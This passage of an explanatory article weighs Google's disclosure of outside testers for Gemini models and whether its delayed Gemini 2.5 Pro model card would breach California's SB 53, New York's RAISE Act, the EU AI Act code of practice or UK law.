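Google has partly met the third demand, to state which outsiders test each model and exactly when. When it launched Gemini 3, it named the same four testers as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and said that UK AISI had early access. It didn't give dates, and in the separate report it didn't say which tester had made which findings. During Argon's restricted stage, Google announced that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. The public therefore learned of government involvement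 before most people could use the model, as the signatories had wanted, but Google didn't name an agency or give a date in the announcement.

In its model cards, framework and safety reports, Google doesn't credit the letter for any of these changes. New laws are at least as plausible a cause. EU duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind lists Anthropic's plan for complying with the California law among the publications that informed it. This shows that the company was paying attention to the law, but not that it changed its behaviour because of it.

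### Would the March 2025 release be lawful today?

| Jurisdiction | When is the safety document due? | Must it be public? | Who can penalise a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | By deployment | Yes | The state attorney general |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | By deployment | Yes | The state attorney general |
| European Union | By market release, with up to 15 business days' grace under a voluntary code | In summary, if needed to deal with the risks; no date set | The European Commission |
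| United Kingdom | No requirement | No | Nobody |

#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

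The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Google hasn't disclosed the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model might have been below that threshold. If it was above, Google would have had to publish the report when it released the model on 25 March. The 16 April card would have been 22 days late and still incomplete. Google didn't add dangerous-capability results or mention outside evaluators until 34 days after the release.

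Google's best argument would come from SB 53's definition of "deploy", which is to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes making a model available for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. Calling a release "experimental" wouldn't exempt it, but the purpose of the release could. Doshi had said that Google wanted feedback so it could improve the model.

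This argument would probably fail. Subscribers and free users of the Gemini app were mostly using a product, even if Google also learned from them. The argument is even weaker from 4 April, when Google began charging developers for heavier use. Even counting from that date, the card was 12 days late and the dangerous-capability results were 24 days late.

The law also has a less obvious gap. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its own framework, but version 2.0 of Google's framework didn't clearly require a full set of tests before every release. Even if the law had applied on 25 March 2025, Google might have been able to comply by publishing a short report explaining that it was relying on tests of Gemini 2.0. That report would still have told the public more than it knew at the time.

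Version 3.1 largely closes this gap, because Google now says it assesses each new frontier model before external deployment. California can also penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a court could now enforce what was a voluntary statement about testing. Google can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

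Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or roughly $1 million every minute and a half. The fine is therefore unlikely to worry Google much, though being sued by its home state for hiding safety results would probably worry it more.

The Gemini 4 releases raise the "experimental" question again in a milder form. If giving Argon to Fairwind partners was a deployment, its report was due on 30 September, not 13 October, and Carbon's was due on 28 October. Google can argue that this was evaluation, because it was gathering feedback while it adjusted the safeguards. But the partners also received the models to find and fix flaws in real software, which sounds like use. The answer depends on which purpose was primary, and for a cybersecurity company protecting its own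 systems, that may well have been use.

#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on when a report is due and what counts as deployment. Google's March 2025 dates would therefore pose the same problem under New York's law, and Google could make the same argument about its purpose in releasing the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

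#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a general-purpose model on the market, which means first supplying it, even for free, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they reach the market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts offering a model through a developer service or a public chatbot as placing it on the market. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro in both ways, so an "experimental" label would be very unlikely to exempt the model.

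The act itself requires developers to keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see, but it doesn't require them to publish test results for dangerous capabilities. The deadline comes from the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which Google signed in 2025. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time they place it on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they are acting in good faith and send an interim report first.

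Even with the full extension of 15 business days from 25 March 2025, the report would have been due on 15 April, the day before Google published its first card. That card also lacked the risk assessment that the code requires. But the code concerns reports to the AI Office rather than public disclosure, so Google could have met the deadline by sending the office a complete report on 25 March and still published the same thin card 22 days later.

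Signatories also agree to publish a summary of the report if this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but the code doesn't set a deadline for it. The EU rules are therefore hardly stricter about when to publish than the pledges Google had already made. They do ensure that a regulator gets the information, which no regulator had a right to in March 2025.

The penalties are much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than $10 billion. The Commission can fine a developer only for breaking the act, so missing a deadline in the code wouldn't be enough by itself, although it would make it harder for Google to show that it had complied. Google has until August 2027 to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro itself into line,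 because the model was already on the market before 2 August 2025.

#### The United Kingdom

UK law doesn't require developers to publish a safety report on an AI model or to give one to UK AISI. Data-protection and online-safety laws cover some of what chatbots do, but they don't set a deadline for reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests. The binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 have not become law. If Google released a model without a model card today, as it did in March 2025, no British authority could penalise it for the omission.

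British users would still benefit from California's law, because anyone can read a report on a public website. But if Google published late, the parliamentarians who signed the letter could only complain again, and a California official would decide whether to sue.
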